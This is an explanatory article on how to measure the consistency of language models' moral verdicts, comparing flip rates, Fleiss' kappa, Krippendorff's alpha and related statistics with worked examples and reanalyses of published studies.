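# Flip rates, agreement coefficients and entropy as measures of AI moral consistency

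## Repeated verdicts on the same dilemmas

A language model does not always give the same verdict when asked the same moral question several times. Moral consistency is how far its verdicts agree. Models usually draw each piece of an answer at random from a probability distribution, so ten runs of one question might yield "wrong" eight times and "not wrong" twice. Rewording the question can change the split further. Researchers usually summarize this variation as one number per model. The common measures are flip rates, the agreement coefficients Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, and the entropy of the answer distribution. All are calculated from the same table of counts, but which of two models comes out as more consistent can depend on the measure.

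### Consistency without an answer key

Most tests of a language model compare its answers with an answer key. Contested moral questions have no agreed key, but researchers can still check a few things, including whether a model repeats its own verdict. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) argue that if two inputs are related in a known way, their true answers must be related in a corresponding way, even when nobody knows those answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. When a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the test cannot show which. Fluri and colleagues found violations in chess engines, in forecasts and in bail decisions, where GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more willing to grant bail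 to a suspect who had committed more crimes. Asking the same question twice is the simplest case of the method, since identical inputs have identical true answers.

This reasoning assumes that a true answer exists, which is disputed for moral questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They hold that correctness is undefined in normative judgment, so researchers cannot dismiss a changing verdict as noise around a true value. For the same reason, two opposite verdicts on one post do not prove an error the way two different valuations of one chess position do.

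Someone who doubts that moral questions have true answers therefore needs another reason to care about consistency. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, find one in moral philosophy. Deontology requires rules that apply to everyone alike, consequentialism a stable ordering of outcomes, and virtue ethics integrity of character. All three presuppose that an agent's commitments do not vary arbitrarily across equivalent situations, so one can ask whether a model applies a framework coherently without deciding which framework it ought to apply. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, similarly treat consistency as necessary for having a value at all. Inconsistent advice is also a practical worry. In an experiment cited by Nokhiz and colleagues, ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley-style dilemmas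 shifted users' own judgments, and the users underestimated how much.

More consistency is not always better. Moore and colleagues point out that a model meant to represent a varied population should vary its answers. Varied answers may also be a reasonable response to a hard case. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models and found that most clearly favoured the commonsense action in unambiguous scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones.

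A high consistency score does not show good judgment. A model that answers "not wrong" to every question, including questions about murder, is perfectly consistent. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) state in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that stability is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding moral arguments that the model, acting as its own judge, preferred. Training reduced how often reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict on ambiguous scenarios, from 14.3% to 6.6%. The rate at which it sided with whoever was telling the story, from both sides of the same conflict, barely changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This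 result from one small model shows that consistency can rise without better judgment, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence from a different experiment, in which constraining models to a consistent ethical framework lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points.

### The verdict table

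A dilemma is one moral question or scenario put to a model, and the scores are averaged over dilemmas. A repeat is one of several answers to the same dilemma. A verdict is the category an answer falls into, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". The verdict table has a row for each dilemma and a column for each verdict, and each cell holds the number of repeats of that dilemma with that verdict. There are $N$ dilemmas, $n$ repeats of each and $k$ possible verdicts, and $n_{ij}$ is the count in row $i$ and column $j$. Every repeat has exactly one verdict, so each row adds up to $n$.

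The layout is older than language models. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, a 1971 paper by the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss, examines how far several raters agree when they sort subjects into categories, as when psychiatrists diagnose patients. Fleiss required the same number of ratings for every subject but allowed different raters for different subjects. For a language model, the repeats take the place of the raters. Barrie and colleagues explicitly count each rerun of a prompt, or each wording of it, as one "rater".

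Counting repeated verdicts discards their order and origin. This is harmless if the repeats on a dilemma are interchangeable, an assumption that Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, finds plausible for Fleiss's own data. The loss can matter when each repeat uses a different wording, because the counts alone won't show whether one wording pushes the verdicts on every dilemma towards "wrong".

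The majority verdict on a dilemma is the one with the highest count in its row. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used it as their reference point, taking the most frequent of three runs as the model's verdict on the unaltered post. They dropped 40 posts that had no majority verdict because the three runs gave three different answers. The share of repeats that give the most frequent answer is a first indication of how lopsided a row is. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, put each condition to 19 model configurations ten times, with five or seven answer options. The median share on the most common answer ran from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. The study compares these figures with chance baselines of 20% and 14%, which are a little low, because ten random answers over five options almost never divide evenly and the most common one will usually hold more than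 a fifth.

The base rate of a verdict comes from its column. It is the share of all verdicts, over all dilemmas and repeats, that fall in that category:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_{ij}$$

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that "Other At Fault", one of five possible verdicts, made up 55.6% of the verdicts on unaltered posts. They attribute this to the forum, where most posts describe a conflict in which the narrator comes off well. The base rate of a verdict therefore depends on the choice of dilemmas as well as the model's tendencies.

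### Resampling and rewording

A researcher can repeat a dilemma by resampling, which means sending the identical prompt again, or by rewording, which means sending a paraphrase, reversing the order of the options, or asking the same question in another format. Barrie and colleagues call stability under resampling *intra-prompt* and stability under rewording *inter-prompt*. The analogy is with one human coder who labels a text twice and two coders who label it once each.

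Identical prompts get different answers mainly because the model samples its answer at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Lowering the temperature does not remove all variation. Barrie and colleagues explain that parallel computation on graphics chips, with rounded arithmetic, introduces small differences between runs, which can change the verdict when two verdicts are almost equally likely. Paraphrasing a dilemma directly changes the probability of each verdict by changing which features of the case influence it.

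A model can give the same answer each time a question is repeated but contradict itself when the question is reversed. A coherent respondent who says "no" when asked whether it approves of a course of action should say "yes" when asked, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports that models often say yes to both or no to both, and cites earlier work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that found the pattern stable across repeated generations. The most extreme case among Huang's ten models was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, with a contrast of −0.91 on a scale where −1 would mean "no" to both questions every time, though he notes that this result rests on fewer readable answers than planned.

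If a model always answers "no" to both the "approve" and "oppose" questions, ten repeats of the "approve" question give ten verdicts against the action, and ten repeats of the "oppose" question give ten in favour. Each set is unanimous, but pooling five repeats of each question gives a 5 to 5 split, the most inconsistent result possible with two categories.

Scherrer and colleagues designed their survey around this difficulty. They put each scenario in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in either order, and sampled several answers to each form. This let them distinguish models that were uncertain on every form from models that were confident within each form but changed their choice between forms. They leave the analyst to decide how much weight each form gets when pooling them, because nobody knows how often real users would choose each phrasing.

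Resampling also gives a baseline for rewording tests, because some answers would have changed without the rewording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' output, therefore began with five identical runs before testing paraphrases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered post three times, and the runs disagreed on 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 8.3% across four models. They attributed the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after trivial edits to noise, but not the 24.3% that flipped when the story was retold from another point of view.

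The second conclusion seems sound, but the first is less certain because the two percentages count different things. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, whereas the 7.5% is the share of single edited answers that differed from the majority of those runs. A fourth run of the unaltered post would probably differ from that majority less than 8.3% of the time, so the trivial edits may have had some effect.

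A reworded dilemma may no longer be the same dilemma. Moore and colleagues read the English paraphrases of 657 controversial questions and removed three that had changed the meaning. Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions at rates of up to 78%, but their prompts varied the framing to bring out slightly different moral tensions, and a model might reasonably answer some of those differently. Rewording can affect people's judgments too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a study in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

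### Within a dilemma and across the pool

Consistency can be measured within each row of the table, which shows how far the verdicts on a single dilemma spread, or across the pool of all verdicts on all dilemmas, which the column totals describe. The pool can stay steady even when the verdicts within rows vary. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), another study of models as graders, reran an unchanged evaluation and found that the overall score moved by about one point while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Some consistency scores use only the rows, while others compare the rows with the pool.

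An invented example illustrates the difference. Three models each answer the same ten dilemmas ten times, and every answer is either "wrong" or "not wrong". The arithmetic is the same whether the repeats come from resampling or rewording.

| Dilemma | A: wrong | A: not wrong | B: wrong | B: not wrong | C: wrong | C: not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
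| 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 95 |

Model A splits 9 to 1 on every dilemma, with "wrong" in the majority on five and "not wrong" on the other five. Model B is unanimous on six dilemmas, three each way, and splits 5 to 5 on the other four. It gives the same total number of each verdict as A. Model C is unanimous on five dilemmas and splits 9 to 1 on five, but its majority verdict is "not wrong" every time, so its answers hardly distinguish one dilemma from another. Which of the three is the most consistent?

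## Flip rates

Researchers use "flip rate" for at least four statistics, which differ in what they count as a flip. Which of models A, B and C is the most consistent depends on the statistic used. Model C's flip rate for the same hundred answers is 5% under one statistic and 50% under another.

### Four statistics with one name

The *pairwise flip rate* is the chance that two repeats of the same dilemma, drawn at random, give different verdicts. A row with $n$ repeats contains $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, of which $n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$ agree on verdict $j$. Subtracting the agreeing share from 1 and averaging over dilemmas gives

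$$F_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}\right)$$

When ten responses split 9 to 1, 72 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, so the flip rate, the share of pairs that disagree, is 0.200. When they split 5 to 5, only 40 pairs agree, and the rate is 0.556.

The *majority-deviation rate* is the share of repeats that differ from the most frequent verdict on their dilemma:

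$$F_{\text{maj}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{\max_j n_{ij}}{n}\right)$$

A row split 9 to 1 contributes a flip rate of 10%, and a row split 5 to 5 contributes 50%. However, many researchers drop tied rows, which would lower model B's rate from 20% to zero.

Some researchers instead take a single run as the model's answer and count how often the other runs differ from it. If $b_i$ is the verdict of that *baseline run* on dilemma $i$, the rate is

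$$F_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n-n_{i b_i}}{n-1}$$

Averaged over every possible choice of baseline, this rate equals the pairwise flip rate, but a single baseline can give a higher or lower figure. Model A gives its minority verdict once in ten answers, so on average the baseline run contains the minority verdict for one dilemma out of ten, which gives a rate of 20%. The rate is 11% if the baseline contains no minority verdicts and 29% if it contains two.

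Finally, the *non-unanimity rate* is the share of dilemmas on which at least one repeat differs from the others:

$$F_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j n_{ij}<n\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the row contains more than one verdict and 0 otherwise.

| Statistic | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
| Deviation from one baseline run (average) | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
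| Majority-deviation rate | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Non-unanimity rate | 100% | 40% | 50% |

C is the most consistent model on every row except the last, the non-unanimity rate, where B ranks first and A last. This rate gives a single stray answer the same weight as an even split. A has a stray answer on every dilemma, while B's answers disagree much more but on only four dilemmas.

The four statistics can be just as far apart in real data. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models in several wordings. The questions are not moral ones, but the arithmetic is the same. The models ran with deterministic decoding, meant to ensure that only the wording could change an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with about eight paraphrases each, GPT-4.1's results were as follows:

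- The answer to the original wording differed from the majority result (correct or incorrect) on 3.1% of questions.
- On average, 5.3% of the answers to a question differed from its most frequent result.
- Two randomly drawn wordings of a question gave different results about 8% of the time.
- About 26.5% of questions had at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

Faghih and colleagues call the last of these the non-determinism rate. They report it as 15% in their main results, which seems to be a mistake. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly but only 70.0% correctly in every wording, so at least 24.0% of questions must have had mixed results. The 26.5% follows from more detailed rates in their appendix.

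Their pairwise figure also uses a slightly different formula, one minus the sum of squared shares, which allows the same answer to be drawn twice and counted as agreement. This makes the rate smaller by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, so Model A would score 0.18 instead of 0.20. With only three repeats, the rate is a third smaller, enough to affect comparisons between studies.

A single bad paraphrase can also inflate the non-unanimity rate. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed. If the paraphrase had changed the question in the other 7.6%, and these pairs were spread evenly across questions, nearly half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. When Faghih and colleagues required a second model to approve each paraphrase, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original answer differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%.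 They do not report the non-determinism rate under the stricter check, which could have fallen by more.

### The number of repeats

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering "wrong" to a dilemma and a 10% chance of answering "not wrong". The chance that $n$ repeats do not all agree is $1-0.9^n-0.1^n$, which rises towards 1 as $n$ grows. It rises because each repeat is another opportunity for a different answer, even though the model is no less consistent than before.

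| Repeats | Expected pairwise flip rate | Expected majority deviation | Chance of non-unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 3 | 18% | 9.0% | 27% |
| 5 | 18% | 9.8% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 10.0% | 65% |
| 30 | 18% | 10.0% | 96% |

Even if a model picks the same answer to a dilemma 99% of the time, a hundred repeats have a 63% chance of being non-unanimous. A non-unanimity rate therefore means little without the number of repeats.

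The pairwise flip rate has the same expected value for any number of repeats, but more repeats make the estimate more precise. The majority-deviation rate is somewhat too low in small samples, because the majority comes from the same answers it is compared with. The bias is small when answers to a dilemma split 90 to 10 and larger when the split is closer. With a 60 to 40 split, the expected rate is 24% at three repeats and 35% at ten, and it approaches 40% slowly.

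The number of repeats can even change which model looks better. A study with ten repeats can estimate what it would have found with fewer, since the chance that $m$ repeats drawn from a row all agree is

$$\sum_j \binom{n_{ij}}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}$$

For three repeats, this gives expected non-unanimity rates of 30% for A, 33% for B and 15% for C. B is now the least consistent, although it was the most consistent with all ten repeats. Three repeats already show most of B's even splits, and its six unanimous dilemmas stay unanimous however many repeats are run. Further repeats mainly reveal the rare dissenting answers of A and C.

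### Flip rates on Reddit dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva have published one of the largest sets of flip rates for moral verdicts. They had four models judge 2,939 Reddit posts and eleven altered versions of each, which produced about 129,000 verdicts on altered posts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the four, wrote the alterations. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and found that all preserved the central conflict, though 6% failed another check, such as one for awkward wording.

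The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information to say. Each model judged each altered post once, and a flip is a verdict that differs from the majority verdict from three runs on the original. The measure is thus a form of majority deviation, but the verdict on the altered post is not counted in the majority.

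The eleven changes fall into three families:

- **Surface edits** deleted an inessential sentence (7.9% of verdicts flipped), changed a trivial detail (6.9%) or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather (8.1%).
- **Changes of point of view** retold the post in the first person without Reddit's vocabulary (21.3%) or in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person" (27.3%).
- **Persuasion cues** came in two directions. In three of them the narrator expressed guilt (10.5%), reported that friends disapproved (11.6%) or admitted to a pattern of such behaviour (12.1%). In the other three the narrator denied any wrongdoing (11.0%), reported that friends approved (9.1%) or described the other party as a repeat offender (10.6%).

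Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions without changing the post. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt (a separate message that sets up the model's task), or removed the instructions and let the model respond freely.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
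| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Nothing (three runs disagree) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Explanation first | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

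Across all eleven content changes, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. This average depends on the mix of changes, since six of the eleven are persuasion cues and only two are changes of point of view. Giving each family of changes equal weight would raise the average to 14.2%.

The rates in different rows do not all measure inconsistency in the same sense. A persuasion cue adds information, and a reader who learns that the other party has done this before might reasonably change their mind. The 24.3% point-of-view rate may reflect the instructions as well as the perspective, because the study's prompt templates give the retold posts different instructions and different names for the verdicts. Changing the instructions alone flipped over a fifth of verdicts.

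The last three rows come from 100 original posts, chosen so that four of the verdicts were equally common. Some of these verdicts flip far more often than others, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical sample of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the choice of instructions matters more than anything else they varied, but how much more is uncertain, because they compare a sample rich in easily flipped verdicts with the full collection. The 55.0% rate also depends on a model that assigned each free response to a verdict. In a validation sample, that model agreed with one human annotator only 47.5% of the time and with another 55.9%, so some of the apparent flips are probably classification errors.

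These results also include non-unanimity under other names. The three sets of instructions that asked for a fixed verdict disagreed in pairs 22.8%, 22.5% and 28.0% of the time, but 35.2% of verdicts "change" when all three are considered together. That 35.2% is the share of cases in which the three verdicts are not all the same, and it exceeds each pairwise rate because three verdicts have more chances to differ than two. Similarly, 7.5% of verdicts flipped after surface edits, but 41% of posts had at least one flip in twelve chances, from three edits and four models. If flips had occurred at random, about 61% of posts would have had one, so they must cluster on certain posts.

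### The noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the surface flips largely to noise. They measured a "noise floor", the share of original posts on which a model's three runs disagreed. It ranged from 3.9% to 13.4%, and the surface flip rate of 7.5% falls within that range.

The comparison itself is doubtful. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits, above its floor of 3.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped on 7.1%, above its floor of 6.2%. The average falls within the range only because DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had higher floors.

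The larger problem is that the floor counts posts whose three answers are not unanimous, while flips are single answers that deviate from a majority. A post with a 2 to 1 split counts fully toward the floor, though only one of its three answers deviates. Measured the same way as flips, the floor is about a third as large, 2.8% instead of 8.3%.

A third is slightly too generous a reduction, because the majority was chosen from the same three runs. The better comparison is a fourth run of the unaltered post. Suppose that only two verdicts are in play and the less likely one has probability $q$. The chance that three runs disagree is $3q(1-q)$. The chance that a fourth run differs from their majority works out as

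$$q(1-q)\left[1+4q(1-q)\right]$$

The ratio of the second to the first rises from one third when $q$ is close to zero to two thirds when $q$ is one half, so the correct floor for each model should lie between one third and two thirds of the published floor.

| Model | Published floor | Like-for-like floor | Surface flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
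| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| All models | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% |

The like-for-like figures are calculated from the published rates, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva do not report them. They are approximate because a few posts drew three different verdicts. On these figures, surface edits seem to have changed some verdicts for every model except possibly DeepSeek V3. The effect is small, perhaps two to five percentage points on average, but probably not zero. The point-of-view flip rates remain far above the floor under any of these calculations.

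Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled fifteen answers to each of 200 original posts, which allows a direct check of how often twelve of the answers differ from the majority of the other three.

### Subtracting the retest rate

A cleaner design measures noise and flips in the same way, then subtracts the noise from the flips. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* with 50 clinical dilemmas, each a choice between two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, the choice is between keeping a premature baby with severe brain haemorrhages on a ventilator, as the parents wish, and giving comfort care.

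The researchers tested three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model first answered the original cases ten times, and its baseline was the choice it made in more than half of those runs. The researchers then reworded the phrases that carried the ethical content, at five levels from 20% to 100% of the words, and ran each version ten times. The flip rate is the share of runs on the reworded cases in which the model's choice differed from its baseline. For contrast, they also reversed the ethical content, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other.

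When the unaltered cases were retested, 3% of answers differed from the baseline. Paraphrasing produced flip rates below 9% at every level, and reversing the content produced a rate of 23%. Subtracting the 3% retest rate leaves less than 6 percentage points for paraphrasing and 20 for the reversal. Chandak and colleagues call this difference the flip delta.

The paper calls the paraphrase rates statistically indistinguishable from the retest rate because a rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.58). But if most versions have no flips, a rank test can easily miss an increase confined to a few cases. A second test did find that flips rose slightly with the intensity of the paraphrase. The retest rate also appears to come from the same runs that determined the baseline, which would make it slightly too low and the flip delta slightly too high. With ten runs and mostly lopsided answers,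 this bias should be small.

A more basic limitation of subtraction is that changes in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Suppose two dilemmas each have a 90/10 split, and a paraphrase moves one to 80/20 and the other to 100/0. The flip deltas are plus and minus 10 points, so their average is zero even though both splits changed.

Comparing pairs avoids this. Let $q$ be the probability of "wrong" under the original wording and $r$ its probability under the new one. Two answers from different wordings disagree with probability $q(1-r)+r(1-q)$. Two answers from the same wording disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$ or $2r(1-r)$. Subtracting the average of the two within-wording rates from the between-wording rate leaves exactly

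$$(q-r)^2$$

The average squared shift is never negative, and it is zero only when the wording makes no difference. In the example, each dilemma contributes 0.01. Squaring makes small shifts look very small, so a researcher who wants the typical size of a shift can take the square root of the average, which is 10 percentage points here.

Chandak and colleagues also report a less strict measure of consistency, the share of cases on which at least 90% of a model's answers agree. In their main experiment, with twelve models and ten answers per case, the median model met this standard on 82% of cases. They later reran the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which met it on 92%, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2. Allowing one dissenting answer in ten makes a large difference. In the invented example, A and C would meet the standard on every dilemma and B on only 60%, so A would move from last place on non-unanimity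 to joint first.

A low flip rate is desirable only where the verdict should stay the same. When the patient's preference is reversed, a model that never flips may be ignoring the patient. The 23% flip rate is evidence that the three models respond to the ethical content, but it cannot show whether they respond often enough, because nobody established how many of the reversed cases should have a different answer.

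### The direction of flips

All four statistics count a flip from "wrong" to "not wrong" the same as a flip the other way. Directional flip rates separate the two by conditioning on the first answer. Faghih and colleagues report the chance that the majority answer across paraphrases is incorrect when the model answered the original wording correctly, and the chance of the opposite change.

For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the chance of a correct answer becoming incorrect is 1.9%, and the chance of an incorrect answer becoming correct is 22.4%. The second rate is based on only about 58 questions, the ones the model originally got wrong out of 970. Roughly 17 answers went from correct to incorrect and 13 from incorrect to correct, so accuracy barely changed. A directional rate should therefore be reported with its denominator, especially when one of the starting answers is rare.

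Flips in opposite directions can leave accuracy unchanged. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, answered 16.9% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both with the original wording and by majority across paraphrases. But its result differed between the two on 23.1% of questions. About 5.7% of questions went from correct to not correct, and another 5.7% went the other way. On the remaining 11.7%, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

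Moral verdicts have no correct answer to condition on, but one can condition on the verdict itself or count the flips in each direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted flips in each direction after merging their verdicts by whether they blamed the narrator. Content changes moved 5,426 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 3,283 away from it. Changes to the instructions mostly moved verdicts the other way, with 1,715 away from blame and 395 towards it.

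Individual cues with similar flip rates can also differ in how much they shift the overall share of verdicts. Reporting that friends disapproved had a flip rate of 11.6% and increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Denying any wrongdoing, which was meant to help the narrator, had a flip rate of 11.0% and increased that share by 1.9 points.

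## Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

A flip rate doesn't account for agreement that would occur by chance. Model A's pairwise flip rate is 0.200, so 80% of its pairs of answers agree, but a model that answered by tossing a fair coin would still agree with itself on half of its pairs on average. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by measuring how far a model's agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. For both coefficients, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they usually give almost the same value on the same verdict table.

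### Fleiss' kappa step by step

The calculation starts with the share of pairs of repeats that agree on each dilemma. The mean of these shares is the observed agreement, $\bar P$, which equals one minus the pairwise flip rate.

Chance agreement depends only on the base rates. Imagine mixing all the verdicts in the table together and drawing one at random, putting it back, and drawing again. Both draws give verdict $j$ with probability $p_j^2$, so the two draws agree with probability

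$$P_e=\sum_j p_j^2$$

Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most it could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on each split dilemma | 0.800 | 0.444 |
| Number of split dilemmas | 10 | 4 |
| Mean agreement over all ten dilemmas | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| Chance agreement | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Kappa | 0.600 | 0.556 |

The same formula can be written with flip rates. If $F_{\text{chance}}=1-P_e$ is the flip rate expected from the base rates alone, then

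$$\kappa=1-\frac{F_{\text{pair}}}{F_{\text{chance}}}$$

Model A flips 40% as often as a model that drew its verdicts at random from the pool, and B flips 44% as often. Since A and B have the same base rates, kappa and the pairwise flip rate must rank them in the same order. Model C has the lowest pairwise flip rate of the three but a kappa of −0.05, because 95% of its verdicts are "not wrong".

Kappa can't fall far below zero when there are many repeats. With $n$ repeats per dilemma, its lowest possible value is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.11 for ten repeats. A model reaches this minimum when its verdicts split in the same proportions on every dilemma.

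### Observed and expected disagreement

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds his coefficient from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two repeats of the same dilemma, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn from the whole pool. If no answers are missing and all disagreements count equally, $D_o$ is the pairwise flip rate.

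Alpha then differs from kappa only in how it draws from the pool. Fleiss' chance agreement allows the same verdict to be drawn twice and counted as agreeing with itself. Krippendorff draws two different entries, which makes the expected disagreement slightly larger:

$$D_e=\frac{Nn}{Nn-1}\left(1-\sum_j p_j^2\right)$$

A and B have a hundred verdicts each, so $D_e$ is 0.505 instead of 0.500. Alpha is therefore 0.604 for A and 0.560 for B. In general, alpha exceeds kappa by $(1-\kappa)/Nn$, which is negligible for a test with a thousand dilemmas.

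This correction can leave most of the small-sample bias in place. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet (2020) drew many small samples from an artificial population of 3,500 subjects, each rated by seven raters, in which Fleiss' kappa was 0.561. In samples of ten subjects, kappa averaged only 0.532. Krippendorff's correction would raise that average to about 0.539, closing less than a quarter of the gap to the population value. The correction treats the 70 ratings in each sample as independent, but ratings of the same subject resemble each other, so they give less information about the base rates than 70 independent ratings would.

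Alpha also allows for missing answers. Fleiss' formula needs the same number of repeats for every dilemma, but a model may refuse to answer or give a reply that fits no category. Krippendorff weights the pairs so that each usable answer counts once. A dilemma with eight usable answers counts twice as much as one with four, and a dilemma with only one is excluded because that answer can't be compared with another. In his worked example, four observers sort twelve items and leave seven of the 48 cells empty. 40 of the remaining 41 values can be paired, and alpha is 0.743.

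However, leaving out refusals can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers "wrong" five times and refuses five times on a dilemma. Its verdicts are unanimous if the analyst treats refusals as missing data, but evenly split if refusal counts as a verdict. Models probably refuse more often on difficult dilemmas, so this choice could change alpha a good deal.

### Ordered verdicts

Some sets of verdicts have a natural order, such as "wrong", "partly wrong" and "not wrong". Kappa counts any two different verdicts as a full disagreement. Alpha can use a distance function, which makes a disagreement count for more when the verdicts are further apart. If $t_g$ is the total number of times verdict $g$ appears in the table, Krippendorff's ordinal distance between verdicts $c$ and $k$ is

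$$\delta_{ck}^2=\left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} t_g-\frac{t_c+t_k}{2}\right)^2$$

The bracket counts the verdicts between the two, plus half of those at each end. $D_o$ and $D_e$ are averages of these squared distances.

The effect can be large. For example, two hypothetical models could each answer ten dilemmas ten times and give 40 verdicts of "wrong", 20 of "partly wrong" and 40 of "not wrong". The distance is 30² = 900 between neighbouring verdicts and 60² = 3,600 between the two extremes.

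- The first model gives "wrong" eight times and "partly wrong" twice on five dilemmas, and "not wrong" eight times and "partly wrong" twice on the other five.
- The second always answers "partly wrong" on two dilemmas. On the other eight it wavers between "wrong" and "not wrong", splitting 8 to 2 on four of them and 6 to 4 on four.

Both models have a pairwise flip rate of 0.356 and an alpha of 0.45 if all disagreements count equally. With the ordinal distance, the first model's alpha rises to 0.78 and the second's falls to 0.12. This seems right, since the first model only softens its verdict while the second reverses it.

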